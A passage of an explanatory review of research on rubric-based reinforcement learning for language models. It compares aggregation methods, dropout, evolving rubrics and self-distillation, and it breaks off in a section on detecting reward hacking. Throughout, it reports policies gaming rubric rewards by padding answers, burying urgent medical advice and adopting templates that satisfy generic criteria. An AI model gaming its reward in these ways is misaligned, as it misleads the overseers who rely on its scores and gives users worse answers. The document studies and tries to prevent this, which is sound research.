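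The limited coverage is harder to fix. A criterion against self-praise does not penalise padding, and one that checks which continent Paris is in will not catch a mistake about its river. A criterion against all factual errors would catch both mistakes about Paris, but the judge would then have to check every claim in the response from its own knowledge, which is the kind of open-ended judgement rubrics were meant to avoid. Some researchers instead revise the criteria during training as new faults appear.

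The reversal may also be due to how the verdicts were combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal, and recovers about a third of the lost quality by changing only how the verdicts are combined and not the medical criteria. Missing penalties therefore cannot fully explain the reversal.

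## The view that adding up the scores is at fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, argues that the weighted sum is at fault. In a sum, points gained on some criteria offset points lost on others, so a response that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with easy material nobody asked for. Response B in the chest-pain example never mentions an ambulance, but it makes up the lost points this way and ties for the highest reward.

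*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a rubric allows this. Its "failure score retention" is the share of the score that a response keeps, in the worst case, after failing one criterion that experts consider core and meeting all the others. If the emergency call is the only core criterion in the chest-pain rubric, that share is 60 per cent. The share is usually higher for longer rubrics. In the 32-criterion rubric for the car accident, a response that leaves out the urgent warning signs but meets every other criterion keeps 96 per cent.

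### Equal pay for unequal effort

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

E[R] = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Raising pᵢ by a given amount always adds the same reward, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the response contains. The researchers compare a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to drink fluids. With equal weights, both add the same reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while the reminder is very easy to write. The model will therefore tend to learn to include reminders first.

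The researchers call this an argument about the objective, not a proof of what the training algorithm will do. A weighted sum never rewards the policy for dropping the urgent decision, because a response with both the decision and the reminder scores higher than a response with either alone. Equal rewards explain why a model learns to meet easy criteria first, but not why it would get worse at decisions it already made well. This may be partly because GRPO reinforces whole responses, including their omissions. The added material may also hide the decision, and the researchers suggest that the key advice is often still there but buried.

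### Coverage and appropriateness

To look for this damage, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps, three times for each reward, and measured the results in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's long, case-specific rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. They test whether the response makes the right decision for this user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Both scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro rather than from a doctor.

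Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved the model during training, they found that appropriateness fell early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

Appropriateness is also a weighted sum, but over only about two criteria per conversation, which leaves little room for points on one criterion to make up for failing another. In answering "My baby has a fever", a policy trained with ProRubric, the researchers' own method, met both criteria that the weighted-sum policy had failed, and its answer was about half as long.

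### The same criteria, combined differently

If the sum is the problem, combining the same criteria in another way should help. The researchers tried holistic aggregation and conjunctive grouping, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it. ProRubric uses the same groups, but a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves.

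| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The three grouped runs ranged widely, from 31.9 to 38.8, but even the lowest beat the best weighted-sum run, which reached 28.4. Coverage also rose, so grouping did better than the weighted sum even on the score the weighted sum most resembles.

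Length alone does not explain the damage. Halving the response limit made answers 42 per cent shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged.

The test of new weights is less conclusive, because it shows only that moderate reweighting fails. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, and put a small penalty on needless tests. Only 13.5 per cent of the criteria counted as critical. If the original weights were equal, one critical criterion in a rubric of 30 would control only about 9 per cent of the reward. In the chest-pain rubric, the emergency call would have to outweigh all the other criteria combined.

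Another common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Under the weighted sum, the strongest penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3, but mainly by stopping the policy from learning, since coverage ended at 28.4, close to where it began. Weaker penalties lowered coverage and barely improved appropriateness.

The penalty worked better when combined with ProRubric. At a middle setting of the penalty, the combination scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which looks like a better compromise than either remedy alone. The researchers had set in advance the lead that ProRubric needed at two settings of the penalty. It met the target at the weaker setting, but at the strongest it led by 4.3 points instead of the required 5.

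### What a group pays for

Write qᵢ for the verdict on criterion i, with 1 meaning that the response meets the criterion or, for a penalty, avoids the fault. Let Wₖ be the total weight of group k and W the total weight of the rubric. The grouped reward is

R = Σₖ (Wₖ / W) Πᵢ∈ₖ qᵢ

A single failure makes the product zero. If the verdicts are independent, the expected value of each product is the product of the probabilities, and differentiating by pᵢ gives the value of getting better at criterion i:

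∂E[R] / ∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in the group

Under a weighted sum, this value is always wᵢ / W. Under grouping, it depends on how often the policy meets the other criteria in the group. Meeting a criterion adds almost nothing if the policy rarely meets the others, but adds the whole group's weight if that criterion is the only one missing.

Suppose the criteria in the chest-pain rubric are split into two groups, one containing the call and the warning against driving, and the other containing the remaining three. In the table, each criterion's probability is the share of the four responses that meet it.

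| Criterion | Probability | Value under a sum | Value when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services now | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Do not let him drive | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| What to tell the dispatcher | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Risk factors | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Later follow-up | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The call is worth six times as much as follow-up advice, up from four times. The rewards for responses A to D become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so A now scores higher than B.

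Grouping hurts response C, which gives the most important advice and nothing else. C now scores the same as D, which gives neither piece of emergency advice. The GRPO advantages are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The advantages of the two responses that include the call add up to +0.39, down from +0.60 under the weighted sum, while those of the two that warn against driving add up to +1.92. Grouping has corrected the order of A and B but, in this batch, weakened the reinforcement of the call.

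The choice of groups also matters. If the call were in a group by itself and the other four criteria formed the second group, B would score 0.6 while A and C scored 0.4, and B would win outright. Grouping prevents compensation only when the critical criterion is in the same group as the criteria that would otherwise make up for it.

### Failure clauses

Grouping can enforce only what the criteria cover. ProRubric therefore ends each paragraph with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. An ordinary negative weight would let the policy earn back the lost points by adding more to the response.

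For the car accident, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), the tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). A response fails the first group if it omits urgent medical evaluation, omits advice not to eat or drink, or presents the situation as non-urgent. When the researchers deleted the explicit failure clauses from all the medical rubrics, appropriateness fell from 36.8 to 34.5.

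The groups are still summed, so a response that fails to recognise the emergency can score 174 of the 233 points, or 75 per cent. Each group has the combined weight of its criteria, so the list of possible causes is worth twice as much as recognising the emergency.

### Why regrouping recovers only part of the loss

Every regrouped or holistic reward in the comparison left the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric's responses still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The researchers attribute the remaining 17-point loss to the addition between groups, but their own results make that unlikely. One variant merged everything into a single group, leaving nothing to add, and appropriateness was 36.9. Holistic aggregation has no sum either and did no better.

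All-or-nothing credit does not seem to be essential. A version of ProRubric that graded each group from 0 to 3 reached 36.3, and the researchers do not claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. In the successful variants, the judge considers several criteria together before giving a verdict. Even in the word-for-word version, the judge decided whether a whole group held, rather than a program multiplying separate verdicts. A judge assessing the emergency advice as a whole may notice that the response buried it, which a judge checking a single criterion could overlook. So the experiments show that scoring criteria separately and then adding the scores does harm, but not how much of the harm comes from the addition.

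*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for the opposite approach, in which a judge compares responses on one criterion at a time. Its informal analysis suggests that a holistic verdict reduces the information about each criterion by a factor of about 1/K² in a rubric with K equal criteria, which would be 1/900 with 30 criteria. The holistic runs still gained more coverage than the weighted sum. The single-group variant does show a drawback of coarse scoring, since every response got the same reward in about two-thirds of its batches and the policy learned nothing from them.

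Aggregation may also matter less outside training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed how the scores were weighted and combined while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation. That is compatible with the medical results, because a fixed set of responses may contain few that miss a vital point but make up the score with easy ones. Training keeps producing more of these responses if they score well.

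Ordinary fine-tuning gave the result that reflects worst on all the rewards in the table. The researchers trained the same model to imitate published example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the score on HealthBench's full rubrics about matched ProRubric's, but the model lost 5.7 points on the MedQA exam. The researchers use this run to show that the data were not at fault. It also suggests that a rubric can be good enough to choose among a few answers and still fail when a policy optimises against it for hundreds of steps.

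### Missing penalties and the weighted sum

The word-for-word grouping named no new fault, so missing penalties cannot explain the whole loss.

But another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the missing-penalties account. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

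| Aggregation | Appropriateness without the criterion | With the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding one new criterion while keeping the weighted sum improved results by 8.2 points, almost as much as the 10.8 points from ProRubric, which regroups the existing criteria. Using both improved results by 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of the separate gains. This is consistent with incomplete criteria and separate scoring being largely different faults, both present in the same rubrics.

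The researchers left the new criterion out of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so training on it comes close to training for the test. It also carried far more weight than a normal criterion, as much as an average ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the whole rubric. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined, all the absence criteria together carried only 8.6 per cent of the weight. A broad penalty may work in a weighted sum only if it is too heavy for the points from a few extra facts to offset.

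ProRubric doesn't separate the two explanations cleanly either. Its failure clauses are penalties, even though the researchers present them as part of the aggregation.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria deserve credit only if another is met. For example, advice on what to tell the dispatcher is of little use to someone who does not know they should call. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weighted sum gives credit for such advice anyway, and proposes a less strict remedy than all-or-nothing groups.

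Their method, GEAR, marks the dependencies between criteria before training starts. A prerequisite can be weak or strong. An activation link marks a criterion that applies only in some circumstances, such as a penalty for leaving out caveats when the response gives medical advice. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, the adjusted score is

q̂ᵢ = pᵢ Πⱼ [q̂ⱼ + (1 − q̂ⱼ) λⱼᵢ]

where the product covers every criterion j on which i depends. The factor λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that survives when j is not met: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. The adjusted scores then go into the usual weighted sum.

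The next table applies this to the chest-pain responses, treating the call as a strong prerequisite for everything else. It also includes a stricter rule that Yu and colleagues use in RLR³, which sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
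| No reward without the call | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Call as a strong prerequisite | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Both rules that single out the call rank C above B, as a doctor presumably would. The soft version also keeps a small difference between B and D, so the policy can still learn something from a batch in which no response mentions an ambulance.

The drawback is that the reward depends much more on one verdict. If the judge overlooked the call in response A, its reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 under the weighted sum, to 0.04 with the strong prerequisite and to 0 under the strict rule.

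This may be why strict dependencies did badly in training. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and a larger judge scored it on 500 HealthBench conversations. Averaged over three runs, the weighted sum reached 56.7, strict gating 54.6 and GEAR 62.9. With the links rearranged at random, the score was 55.8, so GEAR's improvement depends on sensible links. In 300 human-labelled cases, strict gating kept 23 per cent of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65 per cent.

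Part of the gain again came from the criteria. The researchers wrote the same conditions into the text of each criterion and then used a plain weighted sum. Across two policies and three benchmarks, this raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR raised it to 73.3. Clearer wording was enough to produce more than half of GEAR's improvement. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that no dependency can restore a criterion that the rubric omits.

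All these scores come from rubrics, so they cannot show whether GEAR avoids the fall in appropriateness. The closest evidence is a blind comparison in which people preferred GEAR's response to the weighted sum's in 73 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. The comparison measured how well the responses appeared to fit the rubric, not whether experts found them accurate.

### Criteria as exam questions

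Other researchers object to the weighted sum on statistical grounds. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equal weights do not give criteria equal influence on the reward, because a judge distinguishes success from failure more sharply on some criteria than on others. They define a criterion's gain as its average score when a response meets it minus its average score when a response does not. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by this gain. With yes/no verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gain averaged 0.71 instead of the ideal 1 and varied widely.

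Equalising the gains made the rankings less accurate, even with the correct labels available. With the judge's raw scores, it lowered the share of batches ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because it magnified noise on criteria with small gains. Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores instead, which improved the rankings. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, and by that standard the best chest-pain response is B, which meets four out of five.

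Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from which questions they answer correctly, not just how many. In the rubric version, each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which describes how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

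P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior that favours average quality. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

The new method gives more reward for meeting hard criteria, which answers the complaint that criteria requiring unequal effort earn equal reward. 科技行者's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, recounts the paper's example of two responses that each meet four of five equally weighted criteria. A weighted sum gives both 0.80. The new method gives +1.61 to the response that missed only the easiest criterion and +1.00 to the response that missed only the hardest.

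However, difficulty is not the same as importance. If telling someone to call an ambulance is the easiest criterion in the rubric, this reward penalizes a response especially lightly for leaving it out. The model assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, and meeting one more always raises the reward, so a response can compensate for missing some criteria by meeting others. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that using several quality targets could accommodate rubrics with explicit trade-offs, but they did not test this.

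Their results are modest. Averaged over four datasets, the share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, with one training run in each case. All three policies also gave shorter responses, by 11 to 48 per cent, which may matter more than the change in scores because padding often accompanies rubric training. The researchers did not test whether the shorter responses were also more appropriate.

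The network also updates its estimates as the policy improves, so a criterion counts as easier once most responses meet it. The criteria themselves are written before training and do not change.

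## The view that a fixed rubric is at fault

Almost all the remedies so far keep the criteria fixed once training has begun, and on this view that is the underlying fault. A shortcut that satisfies a fixed criterion at one step will satisfy it at every later step, so even a good rubric will stop measuring quality if a policy trains against it for long enough.

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, makes the fullest case that a fixed rubric is at fault. A policy can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. Such generic criteria recur across prompts, so training reinforces the habit on all those prompts. Shan and Shao describe the same problem as overfitting. A rubric is a single estimate of what a good response needs, and the policy adapts to the flaws in that estimate.

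### The rise and fall of the reference score

The idea predates rubrics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied policies trained against learned reward models. According to *Rubric Dropout*, it found that true quality rises, peaks and then declines as optimisation continues.

*Rubric Dropout* looked for this pattern with rubrics by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to HealthBench's 1,000 hard conversations. The reference judge costs 20 times as much per token, which makes it too expensive to grade every training response.

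Both scores rose until about step 240. The reference judge's score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, averaging 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The reference score fell more steeply in science, dropping about 22 points from its peak of 67.5 per cent. The science test consisted of 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

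A constant bias in the reference judge cannot produce this shape. Suppose it scores every policy b points too low, so that a policy of true quality q(t) at step t gets q(t) − b. The change between two steps is then

[q(t₂) − b] − [q(t₁) − b] = q(t₂) − q(t₁)

If Claude's bias as a judge is constant, it cancels when scores are compared over training, so a falling score means falling quality. But if Claude marks down long, heavily formatted answers more than they deserve, its scores would fall as the policy adopted that style, even if the content stayed as good. The researchers acknowledge that the curve cannot rule this out, but the responses suggest a real decline. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every response reached the length limit.

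It is less clear that the fixed rubric caused the decline. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 87.7 per cent of the positive medical criteria as met, and Claude disagreed with almost half of those judgments. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge. The rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* were also fixed, but the policy's HealthBench score barely fell from its peak when the training judge was strong. *Rubric Dropout* does not test a stronger training judge.

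The timing also complicates the claim. Six hundred steps were about 1.3 passes through the training prompts, and the medical score peaked before the policy had started a second pass. The policy was therefore learning habits that work on many rubrics, rather than learning the flaws of individual rubrics through repetition. This fits the argument about generic criteria, but a judge with consistent blind spots could also explain it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also showed that damage can appear quickly, with an early fall in appropriateness.

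### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Better evidence comes from keeping the judge and the criteria the same and changing only which criteria count at each step. The method takes its name from dropout, a technique that switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Here, each training step leaves a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. If mⱼ is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that does not, the reward is

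r(x, y) = Σⱼ mⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ mⱼ wⱼ

The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading. The table applies the rule to the chest-pain example, dropping two of the five criteria at a time.

| Criteria that count | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Call, dispatcher, follow-up | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Driving, risk factors, follow-up | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

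All responses to a prompt share the same selection, called a mask, and the next step uses a new one. If each response had its own mask, two identical copies of B could earn 0.43 and 1.00, and GRPO would reinforce one over the other despite there being no difference between them. Sharing the mask also makes the denominator irrelevant, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to the group.

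Dropout does not change which responses the rubric favours on average. Let uᵢ be the weighted sum of response i's verdicts minus the group's mean, and let δᵢⱼ be its verdict on criterion j minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

E[uᵢ] = (1 − f) × (uᵢ with the full rubric)

Var[uᵢ] = f(1 − f) Σⱼ wⱼ² δᵢⱼ²

So before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, A and B still tie on average. Dropout mainly adds noise, and it adds the most when a response's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of one-criterion shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The formula does not distinguish shortcuts from vital advice. In the chest-pain rubric, the emergency-call criterion adds the most noise for all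 four responses.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One training rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, has three criteria on the upper age limit. The first requires the response to say that the injury becomes much rarer after age 5, the second requires it to explain why, and the third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the first point. If each criterion drops out independently in half the training steps, all three drop out together in only one step in eight, and a habit that satisfies all three still earns reward in the other seven. Block Dropout, a variant of the method, groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so it would drop all three together in half the steps.

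The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy with ordinary dropout.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The difference persisted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. In medicine, dropout mainly improved the substance of the answers. At step 600, the policy trained with half the criteria met 44.0 per cent of HealthBench's context-awareness criteria, compared with 31.3 per cent without dropout, but dropout hardly changed its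 communication score. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

The largest gains were 7.0 points in science and 3.0 in medicine, but the medical gain depends on which of two runs is counted. In one, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.2 per cent with dropout, compared with 23.2 without it. In the other run with the same dropout setting, the average was 23.1. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 also depends on the choice of runs. It comes from comparing the later run of each method, and in the earlier pair ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

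The peaks in the table are also close together, so a developer who stopped the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have had a policy almost as good as the best one trained with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who cannot tell when to stop training.

### Rewriting the rubric as the policy changes

Dropout only varies which existing criteria are used, so it cannot penalise a fault that the rubric omits. Other methods change the rubric's content during training. MetaRubric changes it only between stages, while *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria at every step.

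The OnlineRubrics method starts from a rubric written by people. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control, which is either the original model or the policy at the previous step. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric does not cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. One of them requires that a response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which describes padding.

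The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows how often its responses won comparisons on two benchmarks.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Written by people, fixed | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
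| Plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, control is original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, control is previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Both versions beat the fixed rubric on all three measures. But much of their gain over the initial model seems to come from longer answers, because correcting for length reduces it from about 25 points to 2 or 3. When the researchers trained the same model on expert science questions, the better version scored 38.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.2 per cent for the fixed human rubric, a difference of about four questions.

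The comparison does not show that changing the rubric is what helps. The researchers' own mathematical argument is about missing criteria. Let g be the average training update under a complete rubric, ĝ the update under the actual one, and S a measure of how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. They show that

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ S × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where the sum covers only the criteria that the rubric omits. By this argument, a fixed rubric that contained the new criteria from the start could do just as well. To separate the two explanations, one would have to train a fresh policy on the final, enlarged rubrics and leave them unchanged.

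Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, come closer to such a test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for deep research, which means searching for sources over many steps and writing a long answer with citations. For most questions, a language model first writes criteria from search results, and these stay in force throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's responses and the documents the policy found. It then adds positive criteria that reward useful information the existing criteria miss, and negative criteria that penalise faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more precise. The method deletes added criteria on which all the responses score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores differ most.

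Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In a separate comparison, removing the criteria added during training lowered the score by at most 2 points, so most of the improvement probably did not depend on them. The difference grew over 2,500 steps, as one would expect if a fixed rubric becomes less useful over time. The source of the original criteria mattered about as much. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, criteria based on search results led to an average of 56.7, compared with 54.8 for one general rubric. All four benchmarks also use rubrics, so these results don't show whether readers would prefer the answers.

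The rule for deleting criteria can remove one that is needed later. If every response in a group copies its sources, they all fail the criterion against copying, and the method deletes it. The deletion makes no difference at that step, but a later response that avoids copying will earn no credit for doing so unless GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again. The preference for criteria that divide the responses is also questionable. *Rubric Dropout* tested a related method that gives such criteria more weight, and the policy averaged 27.0 per cent in medicine, compared with 28.2 per cent with no intervention. The researchers suggest that the extra weight may fall on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

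EvoLM, a 2026 system that Shan and Shao describe, uses preferences to decide how the criteria should change. It forms pairs of preferred and rejected responses from the policy's output, and a fixed judge scores both with a rubric. The more the preferred response outscores the rejected one, the better the rubric is taken to be. This gives the system a way to choose between revisions, but if the preferences favour padded answers, the rubrics that separate the pairs best will favour them too.

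Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift. This might happen in OnlineRubrics, which instructs o3-mini to base each new criterion on one of the two responses and not on its own knowledge. This prevents invented requirements, but if neither response tells the user to call an ambulance, the comparison cannot add a criterion for doing so. A feature that looks like a strength in a padded response could also become a new criterion, and the rubric would then reward what the policy already does.

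Both methods limit this risk by keeping the original criteria. OnlineRubrics can also use responses from the original model for comparison, and *DR Tulu* brings in outside documents. When Rezaei and colleagues grouped the new criteria by theme, they found more demands for evidence, practicality and clear organisation. Evidence is hard to fake with a template, but organisation is a generic requirement that a policy can satisfy by adding headings.

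### Using the rubric as guidance

A rubric can also guide training without producing a score. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's text up to each point, and assigns probabilities to the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

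L = (1/T) Σₜ D(P_student(· | x, y₍<t₎), P_teacher(· | x, rubric, y₍<t₎))

Here T is the number of tokens, y₍<t₎ is the text before token t, and D is a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If the student's answer about chest pain has reached "You should", a teacher with the rubric will probably give "call" a higher probability than the student does. Training therefore adjusts the student's probability for that word, whereas GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage.

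The student cannot learn to deceive a judge, because no judge takes part in training. Training also stops changing the student's probabilities once they match the teacher's, whereas GRPO keeps changing them as long as some responses score higher than others. The rubric stays fixed throughout, so if this method avoids the decline, the fixed rubric is less of a problem than the repeated attempt to raise a score based on it.

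The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge for GRPO. Average gains on rubric benchmarks were almost equal. In medicine, they were 6.1 points for self-distillation and 5.9 for GRPO, and in science they were 4.9 and 4.5. GRPO needed about a million judge calls for each medical run. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO's score fell 1.3 points from its peak in medicine and 2.7 in science, while self-distillation was still improving in medicine when training ended.

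The researchers also had a language model extract and check the medical claims in that model's responses to 300 HealthBench prompts.

| | Claims per response | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |

By these figures, a typical response contained about 5 false claims before training, 17 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation. Guidance limited the increase but did not prevent it, perhaps because a teacher working from a list of things to include also writes more.

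GRPO did better with a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matching self-distillation on the medical rubrics and beating it on the science rubrics by 39.2 to 35.9 per cent. Through self-distillation, a model can only learn what it can already do when it can read the rubric. The average gain on the medical rubrics was about a fifth of the improvement the models showed when they could read the rubric. On the science rubrics, it was about a ninth.

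*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a much worse result. Self-distillation with a rubric lowered Qwen3-4B's appropriateness from 54.1 to 41.7 and its coverage from 26.6 to 25.6. The weighted sum and ProRubric left appropriateness even lower, but both raised coverage. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, self-distillation lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 39.2 to 36.6 and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 44.0 to 37.6.

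The researchers attribute this to the response limit, which was 2,048 tokens during self-distillation and 8,192 for the other methods. That may not explain the medical result, because the trained model's medical answers averaged 4,700 characters, and 2,048 tokens of English usually hold well over 8,000 characters. Rezaei and colleagues also found no gain on HealthBench for a similar model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so the method may suit some models better than others.

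In the same comparison, guidance did little good when the rubric score remained the reward. Zhou and colleagues' method shows the policy some criteria while it writes but keeps the weighted sum as the reward. It ended with an appropriateness of 26.7, about the same as ordinary rubric training.

Self-distillation also depends on the quality of the rubric. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) gives the teacher a rubric that a model has learned to write. According to *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), copying such a teacher directly can pass the rubric's errors on to the policy. Penalties may need separate treatment. In *RISED* (2026), the teacher receives only positive criteria, while negative ones influence which responses the student produces during training.

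Removing the judge does not guarantee steady improvement either. *RELAY* (2026) cites several studies in which self-distillation helped at first and then made the model worse. Its method uses the rubric reward alongside the teacher and drops the teacher once the difference between teacher and student has almost stopped shrinking.

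## Whether gaming can be detected during training

A developer who trains a policy on rubrics has to decide when to stop, and the training reward is little help. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward peaked within 25 steps of the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), even though quality had peaked long before in the two runs with the weak judge. Stronger judges can expose gaming, through the exploitation rate or regular regrading as in *Rubric Dropout*, but they are expensive. Researchers tried two cheaper methods in 2026. One searches the training logs for signs of gaming, and the other uses the policy's own probabilities.

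### Planting a known bias

Ordinary training runs are a poor test of a detector, because nobody knows when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by giving the judge a fault of their own choosing. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric as usual, and the other only looks for a particular feature, which earns a bonus:

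reward = clean score + α b

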